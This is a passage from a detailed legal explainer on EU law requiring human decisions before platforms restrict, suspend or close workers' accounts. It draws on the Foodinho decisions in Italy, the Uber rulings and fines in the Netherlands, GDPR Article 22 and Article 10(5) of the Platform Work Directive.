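# Human oversight of algorithmic management, and the rule that only a human may terminate platform work

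## How platforms manage workers by software and close their accounts

A digital labour platform is a company that uses an app or website and automated systems to organise work that individuals do for its customers. Uber does this for car rides and Glovo for meal deliveries. Other platforms sell cleaning, care work, translation or small online tasks such as tagging data. Around 500 digital labour platforms operate in the European Union, according to the Council of the EU's *EU rules on platform work*. People receive offers of work through an account on the platform, and when the company closes the account, that work stops.

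Algorithmic management is the use of software for managers' tasks: assigning work, setting pay, and monitoring, evaluating and disciplining workers. Its harshest form is deactivation, the closing or suspension of a worker's account, which ends access to work through that platform. A company can also restrict an account without closing or suspending it. A restriction is any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including reduced access to assignments.

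Algorithms can wrongly deactivate workers' accounts. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of platform workers in Texas by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. Nearly a third reported at least one deactivation by an algorithm, and nearly half of those workers said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. Because the survey relies on workers' own reports from one American state, it doesn't provide an error rate for Europe.

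The Council of the EU's *Spotlight on digital platform workers in the EU*, last reviewed in May 2025, puts the number of people working through platforms in the EU at 28.3 million for 2022 and gives a projection of 43 million for 2025. The projection of about 43 million is the figure usually cited, and Simet and Bacciarelli give it as the present number. The European Labour Authority (ELA) also treats 43 million as an estimate, though it dates the 28 million to 2021. For most of these people, platform work is a second source of income.

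### From a low score to a closed account

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority against Foodinho, which runs Glovo in Italy, gives a detailed record of how one company manages couriers by software and closes their accounts. The inquiry began after Sebastian Galassi, a courier, died following a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while making a delivery for Foodinho, and newspapers reported that the company had disconnected his account. The company said that an employee, not an algorithm, had closed the account so that nobody else could use it, and that the system had then sent its standard deactivation message in error. The employee recorded the reason as "other" because death was not among the options.

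An ordinary courier in the same city dealt with software at nearly every step. Garante Privacy describes an "excellence score" from 0 to 5, which the platform calculated from the last 28 days of use, giving more weight to recent days. In Florence, the number of orders delivered made up 45% of the score, customer ratings 33%, work in the busiest slots (usually Saturday and Sunday dinner) 17%, and missed check-ins 5%. The system also rescaled each part, and the total, against all the city's couriers. If the lowest courier had 4 and the highest 5, the lowest became 0 and the highest stayed at 5, so a courier at 4.2 would land at about 1. The score therefore measured how a courier compared with colleagues, and where nearly everybody did well, a few bad ratings could lower it sharply. Couriers could not connect a rating to a particular customer or order, which made ratings very hard to dispute.

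Couriers with higher scores had priority in booking work slots, which opened on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m. Foodinho maintained that couriers chose their slots freely, but the authority found fully booked slots every day in Rome and Milan. A low score could therefore mean less work even while a courier's account stayed open.

Within a slot, another program assigned orders based on the courier's vehicle, position and phone battery level, the distance to the pick-up point, and the distance from there to the customer. The system also automatically removed couriers from a slot if they failed to check in, left the area, switched off their location or disconnected.

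Blocks went further, because they stopped a courier from working until some condition was met. The system imposed them by itself on any of six grounds:

- too much customers' cash in hand
- a medical check, which depended on the number of deliveries in the previous 50 days
- earnings at a "5K" limit
- an expired document
- a workplace accident
- missing compulsory training

A person stepped in only afterwards, to review the documents the courier sent and lift the block. Failing or not taking a facial recognition check could also lock a courier's booking calendar. Foodinho suspended the check in July 2022, after faults in the app registered failed attempts and exposed couriers to unjustified blocks, but later reinstated it.

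Foodinho handled suspected fraud differently. Where no customer had complained, it found suspects by running periodic queries on its own data. One query looked for slots on different days booked less than a second apart, which suggested a bot. Another looked for one courier using two accounts in different cities at the same time, which suggested that somebody else had the second account. Foodinho then e-mailed the courier about the suspected misuse, allowed six days for an answer and suspended the account in the meantime. If the courier did not answer, Foodinho sent what its staff called the termination letter. If the courier answered, the operations team read the reply and either reopened the account or sent the same letter.

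It is less clear whether a bad rating could close an account by itself. Foodinho told Garante Privacy that it did not use "bad rating" or "many reassignments" (orders the courier had refused or handed back) as grounds for closing accounts in Italy. But the authority found that both remained in the system until 29 February 2024 and that operators had used them.

In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy and blocked 53,861, or about 17 deactivations and 148 blocks a day. About 36,500 couriers had completed at least one order since January of that year. Employees of outside call centres carried out many of the deactivations, and the company produced no evidence that it had instructed them on how to do this work.

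Foodinho denied taking any solely automated decisions, meaning decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Garante Privacy disagreed about the excellence score, the assignment of orders, the blocks and at least some of the deactivations. The company said its operations team made manual checks, but the authority saw no proof that these affected the outcome. In cases like the bot bookings, it could not see what was left for an operator to check. It fined the company €5 million over its handling of the data of more than 35,000 couriers. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, notes that the standard messages about blocks and deactivations did not tell couriers they could contest the decision. This evidence covers one company in one country, mostly in 2022 and 2023, and several details rest on Foodinho's own statements.

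### The three EU laws

The Italian authority ruled under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on the use of personal data in all sectors. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed, for instance because it is necessary for a contract, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. Foodinho broke the law by making such decisions without these safeguards. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 Dutch regulators imposed a much larger fine, €825 million, on Uber for firing drivers through automated systems.

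The AI Act places duties on providers, who develop or market AI systems, and on deployers, who use them. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, according to the law firm Cooley, applies in stages. The Act classes AI used in employment as high-risk, which brings heavier obligations that do not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

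The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), is the only one of these laws written specifically for platforms. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the directive presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A separate chapter on algorithmic management contains the human-only rule, which requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The authorities that enforce the GDPR also enforce this chapter's data protection provisions, with the same maximum fines. But a directive takes effect through national law, and Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026.

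### What counts as an automated system

Article 2 of the Platform Work Directive defines two kinds of system. Automated monitoring systems are used for, or in support of, "monitoring, supervising or evaluating, by electronic means" how people perform or what they do in the work environment. Customer ratings fall into this category, since Article 9 lists them among the things a platform must disclose about its monitoring. Automated decision-making systems are "used to take or support, by electronic means, decisions that significantly affect" people doing platform work. These include decisions about recruitment, access to assignments, pay, working time, training, promotion, and whether to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.

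Because the Directive's definition of an automated decision-making system includes the words "or support", a platform can't avoid the rules on these systems by adding a person at the end of the process. Suppose that Foodinho's operations team really did examine every suspected fraud and reached its own decision. The GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions would then not apply to those deactivations. But the queries that produced the list of suspects would still be an automated decision-making system under the Directive, because they supported the decision.

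The Directive's definition also does not require artificial intelligence. The rule that blocks an account when the courier holds too much cash only compares two numbers, and the excellence score is essentially a weighted average. Both fit the definition, whether or not they would count as AI systems under the AI Act.

### Who is covered

The Council of the EU classes 93% of the 28.3 million people who worked through platforms in 2022 as self-employed, and it thinks about 5 million of them are probably misclassified. A law covering only employees would have excluded nearly all platform workers until courts had decided their status.

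The Directive uses two terms. A "person performing platform work" is anyone who works through a platform, whatever the contract says. A "platform worker" is someone who has an employment relationship or whom the law deems to have one. Recitals 17 and 54, in the explanatory text before the articles, show which rights each group has. The rules tied to personal data cover everyone who works through a platform. They limit what data platforms may collect and provide for information about the systems, human oversight and the review of significant decisions. Only platform workers have the rights to health and safety at work and to information and consultation about new systems. A freelance courier can therefore insist that a human decide on a suspension, but has no right under the Directive to an assessment of whether the app's delivery times are dangerous.

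Self-employed people who are "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation, roughly traders who reach consumers through an online intermediary, get less protection. Article 11, on explanation and review, does not apply to them, and that regulation's own provisions on review take precedence instead. Article 10, which contains the oversight duties and the human-only rule, has no such exception.

A platform cannot avoid its duties under the Directive by restructuring its business. The Directive applies wherever the company has its seat, as long as people do the work in the EU. Member states must give people who work through a subcontractor the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly, and the platform keeps its duties when an outside firm runs the software.

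### Overseeing, deciding, explaining and reviewing

Short accounts of the Directive tend to mention only one of its requirements for human involvement. Simet and Bacciarelli write that only a human being can decide to suspend or fire a worker. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), reporting the European Commission's statement on deadline day, mentions human review of significant decisions. Both accounts are accurate, but they describe different requirements, and Articles 10 and 11 contain two more.

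Article 10(1) and (2) requires a platform to oversee the system as a whole, even if no courier has complained. It must monitor how automated decisions affect people and evaluate the effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. It needs enough staff with the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override the system's decisions. At Foodinho, an overseer might have asked whether the excellence score was pushing couriers who had been ill out of the weekend slots. If the platform finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, it must act to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

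Under Article 10(5) of the Directive, a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account, or to do anything equally harmful, before the platform acts. Software may flag a case or recommend an outcome. It may still decide lesser matters alone, such as assigning a single order, subject to oversight and the GDPR.

The duty to explain covers far more decisions. Under Article 11(1), a person can ask for an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person at the platform. The contact person, too, must have competence, training and authority. For the most serious decisions, including account closures and refusals to pay, the platform must give written reasons without being asked, no later than the day the decision takes effect.

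Review begins only when the person, or in some countries a representative, asks for it. The platform then has two weeks to send a substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed the person's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. In the Florence example, the operations employee who read a courier's answer during the six days was still deciding whether to close the account. Review would have started after the termination letter. Neither article requires the platform to have different people make, explain and review the decision, so unless national law is stricter, the employee who closed the account could also explain and review the closure.

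## The legal test for an automated decision, and the Uber cases

Before the Platform Work Directive, drivers and couriers in the EU who wanted to challenge an automated deactivation relied mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR, which still applies alongside the Directive. Because the GDPR covers every sector, some of the most useful guidance on Article 22 concerns credit scores and tax returns. This guidance helps explain why courts and regulators did not accept Uber's and Foodinho's accounts of what their staff did.

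Under Article 22(1), people have a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing", a term that covers profiling, if those decisions change their legal position or affect them in a similarly significant way. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU read this right as a prohibition in principle. A company that makes such decisions about drivers without a valid exception therefore breaks the law even if no driver objects.

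### What counts as a decision, and when its effects are serious

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, interprets these terms in detail in its opinion *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). The Dutch government had asked whether the tax office needed new legislation to handle tax returns by software. The authority answered with a general account of Article 22 and did not investigate any actual system.

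The authority reads "decision" broadly, to cover any choice by a computer system that has consequences for an individual. The Dutch text of the GDPR uses the word *besluit*, which has a much narrower meaning in Dutch administrative law, and the authority thought "act" or "choice" would have been a better term. It rejected a narrower reading because a computer could then do someone serious harm without making a "decision", and Article 22 would give that person no protection. By this reasoning, Foodinho's software made a decision each time it removed a courier from a slot for switching off their location, although nobody wrote to the courier about it.

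Profiling means using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. The Dutch authority decides whether processing is profiling by looking at its purpose. A tax office that picks out returns above a certain amount is profiling if it does so because people who claim that much tend to pose a risk, but not if it does so because a different tax rate applies above that amount. Software that marks 1% of applications as risky also profiles the other 99%, as low risk. Article 22 covers decisions without profiling too, so Foodinho's automatic block on couriers who held too much cash could fall under it whatever the company's reason for the limit.

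The main limit is the effect a decision must have. A legal effect is a change in someone's legal position, such as the end of a contract. Other effects count only if they are similarly significant. To judge this, the authority drew on guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in February 2018. An effect is significant if the decision could substantially affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, if it is long-lasting or permanent, or, at the extreme, if it leads to exclusion or discrimination. The test is whether that type of decision could affect people significantly, so a company cannot defend an automated suspension by showing that a particular driver had not planned to work that week.

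The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also gave examples near the threshold. The extra time and trouble of a light, routine, expected check do not normally count as significant. An increased chance of serious consequences can count, and so can effects that recur or carry over into another setting. On a platform, asking a courier to upload a new licence before the old one expires would probably stay below the threshold. Locking the same courier out on a Saturday evening, when they earn most, is more likely to count as significant, especially if it happens repeatedly.

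### When a human's involvement counts

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely" on automated processing, and under the 2018 guidelines a company can't escape it by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For the involvement to count, the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data. In the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, the regulators also expected companies to record how far people are involved in the decision, and at what stage.

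The Dutch authority added that the official who handles a case must understand how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision. Otherwise the official can't judge whether the software flagged the person correctly. The organisation must also be able to account for this, so that the person can defend themselves in court. Suppose a Foodinho operator receives a list of couriers who booked slots for different days less than a second apart. To judge whether a courier used a bot, the operator would need to know why the company set the limit at one second and whether a slow phone connection could produce the same pattern.

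The timing of human review also matters. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens places the human between the system's decision and its consequences. If someone steps in only after the person has felt those consequences, the decision is still solely automated. Foodinho's staff lifted blocks after couriers sent in the missing documents, but by then the couriers had already lost access to work. A single fraud case could therefore involve two decisions. If software suspends an account at once and an employee carefully examines the driver's reply a week later, the termination may be a human decision while the week's suspension remains an automated one.

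In March 2025 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on a fuller account of meaningful human involvement. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the draft required assessors to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm, and to use it when a case warrants it. A company could therefore give its staff full powers on paper and still fail if they never used them. A low rate of reversals may just mean the software is accurate, so it is a reason to look at the individual files, not proof of rubber-stamping. The GDPR does not define meaningful human involvement, though the UK has now defined it in statute.

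### A score on which others rely

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), one company calculated the score and another made the final decision. A lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her. SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay their debts, and banks use that figure when they decide on credit. The woman asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decisions, since the bank decided whether to lend.

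The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all consumer loan cases. The Court was worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted, because the person would then have no such rights against the agency, the only one of the two that could explain the score.

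The ruling matters for platforms because a human who formally makes a decision may still rely heavily on a score. If a delivery company buys a fraud score from a specialist firm, and its own staff close nearly every account that scores above 90, then under SCHUFA the specialist firm may have made an automated decision by producing the score. The judgment does not settle how heavily someone must rely on a score. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens summarised the test as whether the bank "almost always" follows the score, and a company whose staff depart from the score in a fifth of cases could reasonably argue that the score did not decide the matter.

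The case also involved two separate organisations. When a platform both calculates the score and closes the account, the worker has less of a gap in legal protection, because they can bring every claim against the same company. A court might then ask only whether the platform's own staff had any real influence on the outcome.

### The exceptions and the safeguards

Article 22(2) permits solely automated decisions when they are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent.

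Platforms have the most to gain from the contract exception, where the dispute is over the word "necessary". Under the 2018 guidelines, the test is strict, and an automated decision is not necessary if the company could achieve the same goal effectively by less intrusive means. The regulators accepted that volume can make routine human involvement impractical, and gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and uses software to draw up a shortlist. Assigning thousands of meal orders an hour looks much like this example, but closing accounts does not. Foodinho deactivated about 17 accounts a day in Italy in 2022, few enough for a small team to have examined one by one.

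Consent is a weaker basis because the GDPR requires it to be freely given, and a driver who must accept automated decisions or lose access to the app has little freedom to refuse. The GDPR also sets stricter limits on solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, including health data and biometric data that identify a person. A company may make such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must have suitable safeguards in either case. These limits could matter for facial recognition checks that lock a courier out of the booking calendar.

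When a company relies on the contract or consent exceptions, Article 22(3) also requires it to provide at least human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest the decision. Even a company with an excellent appeals process breaks the law if no exception covers the automated decision.

The safeguards also depend on people knowing about them. According to PPC Land, a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026 found that almost two-fifths of people in the Netherlands were unaware of their right to have a person step in when software makes a decision about them.

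### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission wants to loosen the contract exception. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws published on 19 November 2025, would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. This would remove the strongest objection to automated deactivation under the present test, that an employee could have reviewed the case.

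The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would change Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a list of permitted uses. The new wording would not by itself allow more automated decisions, because such a list can cover exactly the same cases as the exceptions. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the Court of Justice based its reading of Article 22 in SCHUFA partly on the article being a prohibition.

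The member states resisted the new structure. A first draft of their position appeared to drop it, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A second compromise text, in April, kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions, according to the Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). But the text's recital 38 gave companies part of what the Commission had offered them. It would clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even where automated processing is not the only way to take it. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law and do not bind as articles do, but a platform's lawyers would certainly cite this one.

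The proposal is still some way from becoming law. Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments and that Parliament had not yet adopted a position. Until it does, the two institutions cannot negotiate a final text.

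Under the Commission's version, platforms that close accounts by software would still have to show that the automated decision was necessary for the contract in some sense, and to offer human intervention afterwards. The Platform Work Directive's human-only rule would also continue to apply to deactivations, with no exception for contracts or consent.

### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

The first major court cases on Article 22 and platform work took place in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain and use their data, brought them in support of the British App Drivers and Couriers Union. The cases were also against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in the UK.

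In one case, Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, on suspicion of fraud. The drivers said that software had made the decision and that Uber had never properly told them what they were accused of. Whether the decision was solely automated mattered because the GDPR entitles a person subject to such a decision to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If a human had decided, the drivers could still ask for their personal data, but Uber would not have to explain its fraud detection under that provision.

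Uber replied that its software only produced the first signal. It said that a specialised risk team in Kraków then investigated, and that Uber closed an account permanently only when two employees agreed. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in March 2021. It also found that the temporary block the software had imposed before the investigation had no lasting effect, and so did not affect the drivers significantly enough to meet the legal test. In the case against Ola, however, the same court found that the company's system made a solely automated decision when it deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it treated as invalid.

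On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed with the district court about Uber's risk team. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the court saw too little evidence that they had really intervened. It regarded their part in the decisions as little more than symbolic. The two courts broadly agreed on what the law required but disagreed on how much Uber had to prove. The district court accepted a description of the procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence, which only Uber could have supplied, that people capable of reaching a different conclusion had examined these drivers' cases.

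In the companion cases, the court also applied Article 22 to systems that allocated rides and gave drivers fraud scores. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later drew on these rulings to explain what counts as a significant effect. Some systems influenced how much work drivers received, and therefore their income. Others produced serious accusations that could lead to a report to the taxi regulator or the loss of a taxi licence. Repetition also mattered, because each successive decision affected the driver's earnings. A single ride offer may be worth only a few euros, but the system makes such decisions about the same driver all day.

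The court of appeal ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the automated decisions, but Uber did not do so to the courts' satisfaction. In October 2023, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023), the district court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties to two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. Uber had argued that more disclosure would reveal trade secrets, that "very specific circumstances" had led it to flag the accounts, and that human teams had reviewed the decisions. The penalties were for withholding the information and did not compensate the drivers for losing their work or oblige Uber to take them back.

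### Foodinho and the missing evidence

The Italian data protection authority reached similar conclusions about Foodinho in two decisions. In June 2021 it fined the company €2.6 million. Foodinho had used automated systems to score couriers and decide who could book the best slots. It lacked adequate measures to check that the results were accurate and fair, or to let couriers obtain human intervention and contest a decision. The authority ordered it to introduce such measures.

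The November 2024 decision, which carried a €5 million fine, added the blocks and some of the deactivations. Foodinho's defence of manual checks failed for lack of evidence, much as Uber's had in Amsterdam. But better records would not have helped Foodinho in cases like the bot bookings, where the query seemed to settle the matter. To make the human involvement meaningful, the company would have had to give the operator more to consider, such as the courier's explanation or booking history, and the freedom to act on it.

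The excellence score also shows how Article 22 can apply even when a platform does not close an account. A courier with a low score could choose only from the slots others had left, so the ranking directly affected income twice a week, when new slots opened.

### The €825 million fine

The largest penalty under Article 22 began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the file went to the Netherlands because the GDPR gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment. CNIL took part in examining the evidence and the draft decision.

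The complaint had already led to two fines on other grounds, one of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and one of €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. In its decision on automated deactivation of 17 August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings against Uber, which followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated a driver's account when they flagged suspected fraud or when the driver's customer ratings fell too low, and the deactivation became permanent if the ratings stayed low. Signs of fraud included unnecessary detours to inflate the fare and trips that drivers accepted without intending to complete, according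 to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to the authority, Uber has since stopped both infringements.

CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention", so the authority hardly had to consider whether human involvement was token. It had no need to examine anyone's qualifications or files, which the Amsterdam appeal court had done. The effect was also clear, because a driver with a blocked account could not earn anything through Uber. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a computer "should not make decisions on its own" when they have such consequences.

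The Dutch authority went further on temporary suspensions than the Amsterdam District Court did in 2021. Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. The district court had accepted a similar argument. The authority treated the suspensions as significant in themselves because the driver's income stopped at once. If the courts uphold this on appeal, Article 22 would require an employee to review the case before the suspension begins, unless one of the exceptions applies.

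The reported findings on fraud concern only temporary blocks, so they do not really contradict Uber's claim that it reviews fraud cases before closing an account permanently. The dispute about permanent deactivation is over low ratings. The Dutch authority says that a computer sometimes made the final decision in these cases, while Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber's position slightly differently, saying that the company no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. "No longer" suggests that it once did, but the phrase may be the reporter's and not Uber's. A court can settle this factual question from Uber's records.

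Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It says that few drivers were affected and that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number is small for a company of Uber's size, and it may well help Uber on appeal, because the GDPR requires fines to be proportionate and lists the number of people affected among the factors for setting them. But the figure covers one year of a longer period and leaves out the temporary blocks for suspected fraud. The Dutch authority has not published a total, so nobody outside the case can tell how many drivers lost income.

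The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, which PPC Land puts at about €44.5 billion worldwide in 2025. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of turnover, or roughly €1.78 billion here. Uber's fine was about 1.85% of turnover, a little under half the maximum. It was also 165 times the fine on Foodinho for comparable conduct, a difference that reflects the size of the companies far more than the number of workers they locked out. Foodinho blocked accounts 53,861 times in a single year.

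Uber also replied that drivers can dispute a suspension. That option would help a company relying on the contract exception, which requires the safeguards in Article 22(3), but it does not show that a human took part in the original decision. The Italian authority faulted Foodinho for lacking those safeguards, whereas the Dutch authority found that Uber had violated the prohibition itself. A company guided only by the Italian decisions might think it enough to offer human review on request, but relying on that would be risky after the Dutch decision.

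Uber has appealed, and by 8 October 2026 there was no final judicial decision, according to the European Data Protection Board. The company is also still contesting the fines of €10 million and €290 million. Appeals against large GDPR fines often succeed at least in part or take years. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was under legal challenge. The size of this fine is therefore provisional. The finding that temporary blocks need a human decision is likely to matter more to other platforms than the fine's size, but the appeal could reverse that finding too.

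### The class action over pay and the allocation of rides

A fine goes to the state, so drivers who want compensation have to sue. A Dutch foundation, Stichting WIE International, has brought a class action against Uber on behalf of everyone who has completed at least one ride through its driver app since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation's extract from the summons, sets out its claims. No court has ruled on these allegations.

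In the extract, which does not concern deactivation, the foundation alleges that Uber breaks Article 22 when its software decides, without human involvement, which driver gets a ride and how much the driver earns from it. The foundation says none of the exceptions applies. It also alleges that Uber unlawfully used drivers' personal data to train its algorithms and sent their data to the United States without adequate protection between August 2021 and November 2023. It wants Uber to stop the automated decisions, destroy the data used for its pricing and allocation models, and pay damages.

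The claim about ride allocation is more ambitious than the case over blocked accounts. Passengers would not wait for an employee to approve each ride offer, so Uber could argue much more strongly that automation is necessary for the contract than it could for deactivation. The Amsterdam appeal court's reasoning about repeated effects on income helps the foundation show that allocation is significant, but it does not answer the necessity argument. If the contract exception applies, the dispute would move to the safeguards, and to what it would mean for a driver to contest the allocation of a ride that another driver has already completed.

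The foundation's loss figures come from Oxera, an economics consultancy it commissioned. In a provisional report, Oxera found that 48% of the drivers in its Dutch data were earning less per hour on balance, with an average fall in income of €7,508 a year. In its UK data, the share was 66.7% and the average fall was £5,337. Oxera's data came from drivers who had requested their own records, and drivers who suspect they are losing money may be more likely to ask. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing its own class action to seek compensation for drivers.

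## The rule that a human being must take the decision

Article 10(5) of the European Union's Platform Work Directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's contractual relationship or account, "or any other decision of equivalent detriment". Under the GDPR, a platform can argue that an automated suspension was too short to matter, or that its contract with the driver made automation necessary. The Directive leaves much less room for either argument.

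### Which decisions need a human

The article covers both the contract and the account, so a platform cannot avoid the rule by closing a courier's account while leaving the contract formally in force. Nor can it avoid the rule by calling the closure temporary, because the article also covers suspensions.

"Restrict" is the broadest of the three verbs. Recital 46 defines restricting an account as "any limitation" on what work a person can do through it, and expressly counts limits on access to assignments. All six of Foodinho's automatic blocks would fit this definition, and so would a setting that let a courier log in but hid the weekend slots. Neither the article nor the recital sets a minimum duration or severity.

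A platform could still argue for a narrower meaning. Recital 46 begins with platforms that do not formally end the relationship but restrict the account, which suggests that legislators were thinking of restrictions used in place of dismissal. Recital 48 justifies the rule by the "serious impact" of the decisions it covers. The word "other" in "any other decision of equivalent detriment" also implies that every decision on the list causes a certain amount of harm. On this view, a limit that lasts ten minutes and causes the courier no loss is not a restriction. The argument has some force, but a court would have to read a threshold into an article that begins with "Any decision". Legislators who wanted a threshold had an obvious model in Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

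"Equivalent detriment" extends the rule to measures that do similar harm under another name. A company might leave a courier's account open and keep offering orders, but at a rate so low that the courier could not sensibly accept them. The article gives no standard of comparison, and the measures it lists range from losing an account permanently to losing a Saturday evening's work. Many pay penalties would need a human decision if a measure only had to match the mildest restriction, but almost none would if it had to match termination.

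Article 11 lists refusal to pay for completed work alongside restriction, suspension and termination among the decisions that require written reasons, but Article 10(5) leaves it out. Legislators apparently did not think that a person had to make every such refusal, but it doesn't follow that software may make all of them. Withholding a month's earnings can hurt a driver more than a two-day suspension, and a court could hardly call it less detrimental. A deduction for one cancelled ride would probably not require a human decision.

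The rule protects people who already perform platform work. Article 7, which bans certain uses of personal data, expressly applies from the start of recruitment, and Article 9 entitles applicants to some information about the software that assesses them. Article 10 has no similar provision for applicants. A platform can therefore probably let software reject a new applicant without breaching Article 10(5), although Article 22 of the GDPR may still forbid it. A driver who reapplies after being deactivated is a harder case, because the refusal may continue the earlier exclusion.

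### What "taken by a human being" demands

Recital 48 cites the GDPR's minimum safeguards for solely automated decisions, then adds the human-only rule "in addition to" the GDPR's requirements. Under the GDPR's contract exception, software may close an account if a person is available to review the decision afterwards. Article 10(5) requires a person to take the decision in the first place. If software suspends a driver's account on Monday and a careful employee restores it on Wednesday, the review limits the damage, but the platform has still broken the rule.

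Article 10(5) also has no exception for contractual necessity, for consent or for decisions that another law authorises. Recital 39 states that platforms should not rely on consent to process workers' data. A platform and a trade union cannot agree to drop the rule either. Article 28 of the Directive lets member states allow collective agreements that depart from the articles on health and safety and on consultation, and in some cases from the article on access to information about platform work. For Article 10, it allows only more specific rules that protect people's data.

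Article 10(5) also differs from the GDPR in that its wording is not limited to automated decisions. The rest of Article 10, like Article 11, concerns decisions "taken or supported by" automated systems, but Article 10(5) omits those words. A suspended courier therefore does not have to show what kind of software the platform used, or that it meets the Directive's definition of an automated decision-making system. A platform could reply that the heading of Article 10 refers to automated systems and that recital 48 places the rule "in the context of algorithmic management". The disagreement will seldom affect a result, because if no software was involved, a person nearly always made the decision. It could matter for a contract clause under which the relationship lapses after 90 days without a delivery. The worker would argue that the platform ended the relationship without a human decision,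 and the platform would argue that nobody made a decision.

The Directive does not define what it means to take a decision. The better view is that a person takes a decision only if they consider the case and could decide otherwise, so a decision under Article 10(5) must meet at least the GDPR's test for meaningful human involvement. The article's text does not require "meaningful" involvement or an examination of the file, so read literally, it is satisfied if a person presses the button. But if an employee signs whatever the software proposes, the decision is still solely automated under the GDPR, and the literal reading would let the same signature satisfy a rule that legislators meant to add to the GDPR. Article 10(5) does not say that the person must work for the platform itself, and Article 10(2) sets qualifications for overseers but does not expressly apply them to whoever decides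 to close an account.

### How the sentence entered the Directive

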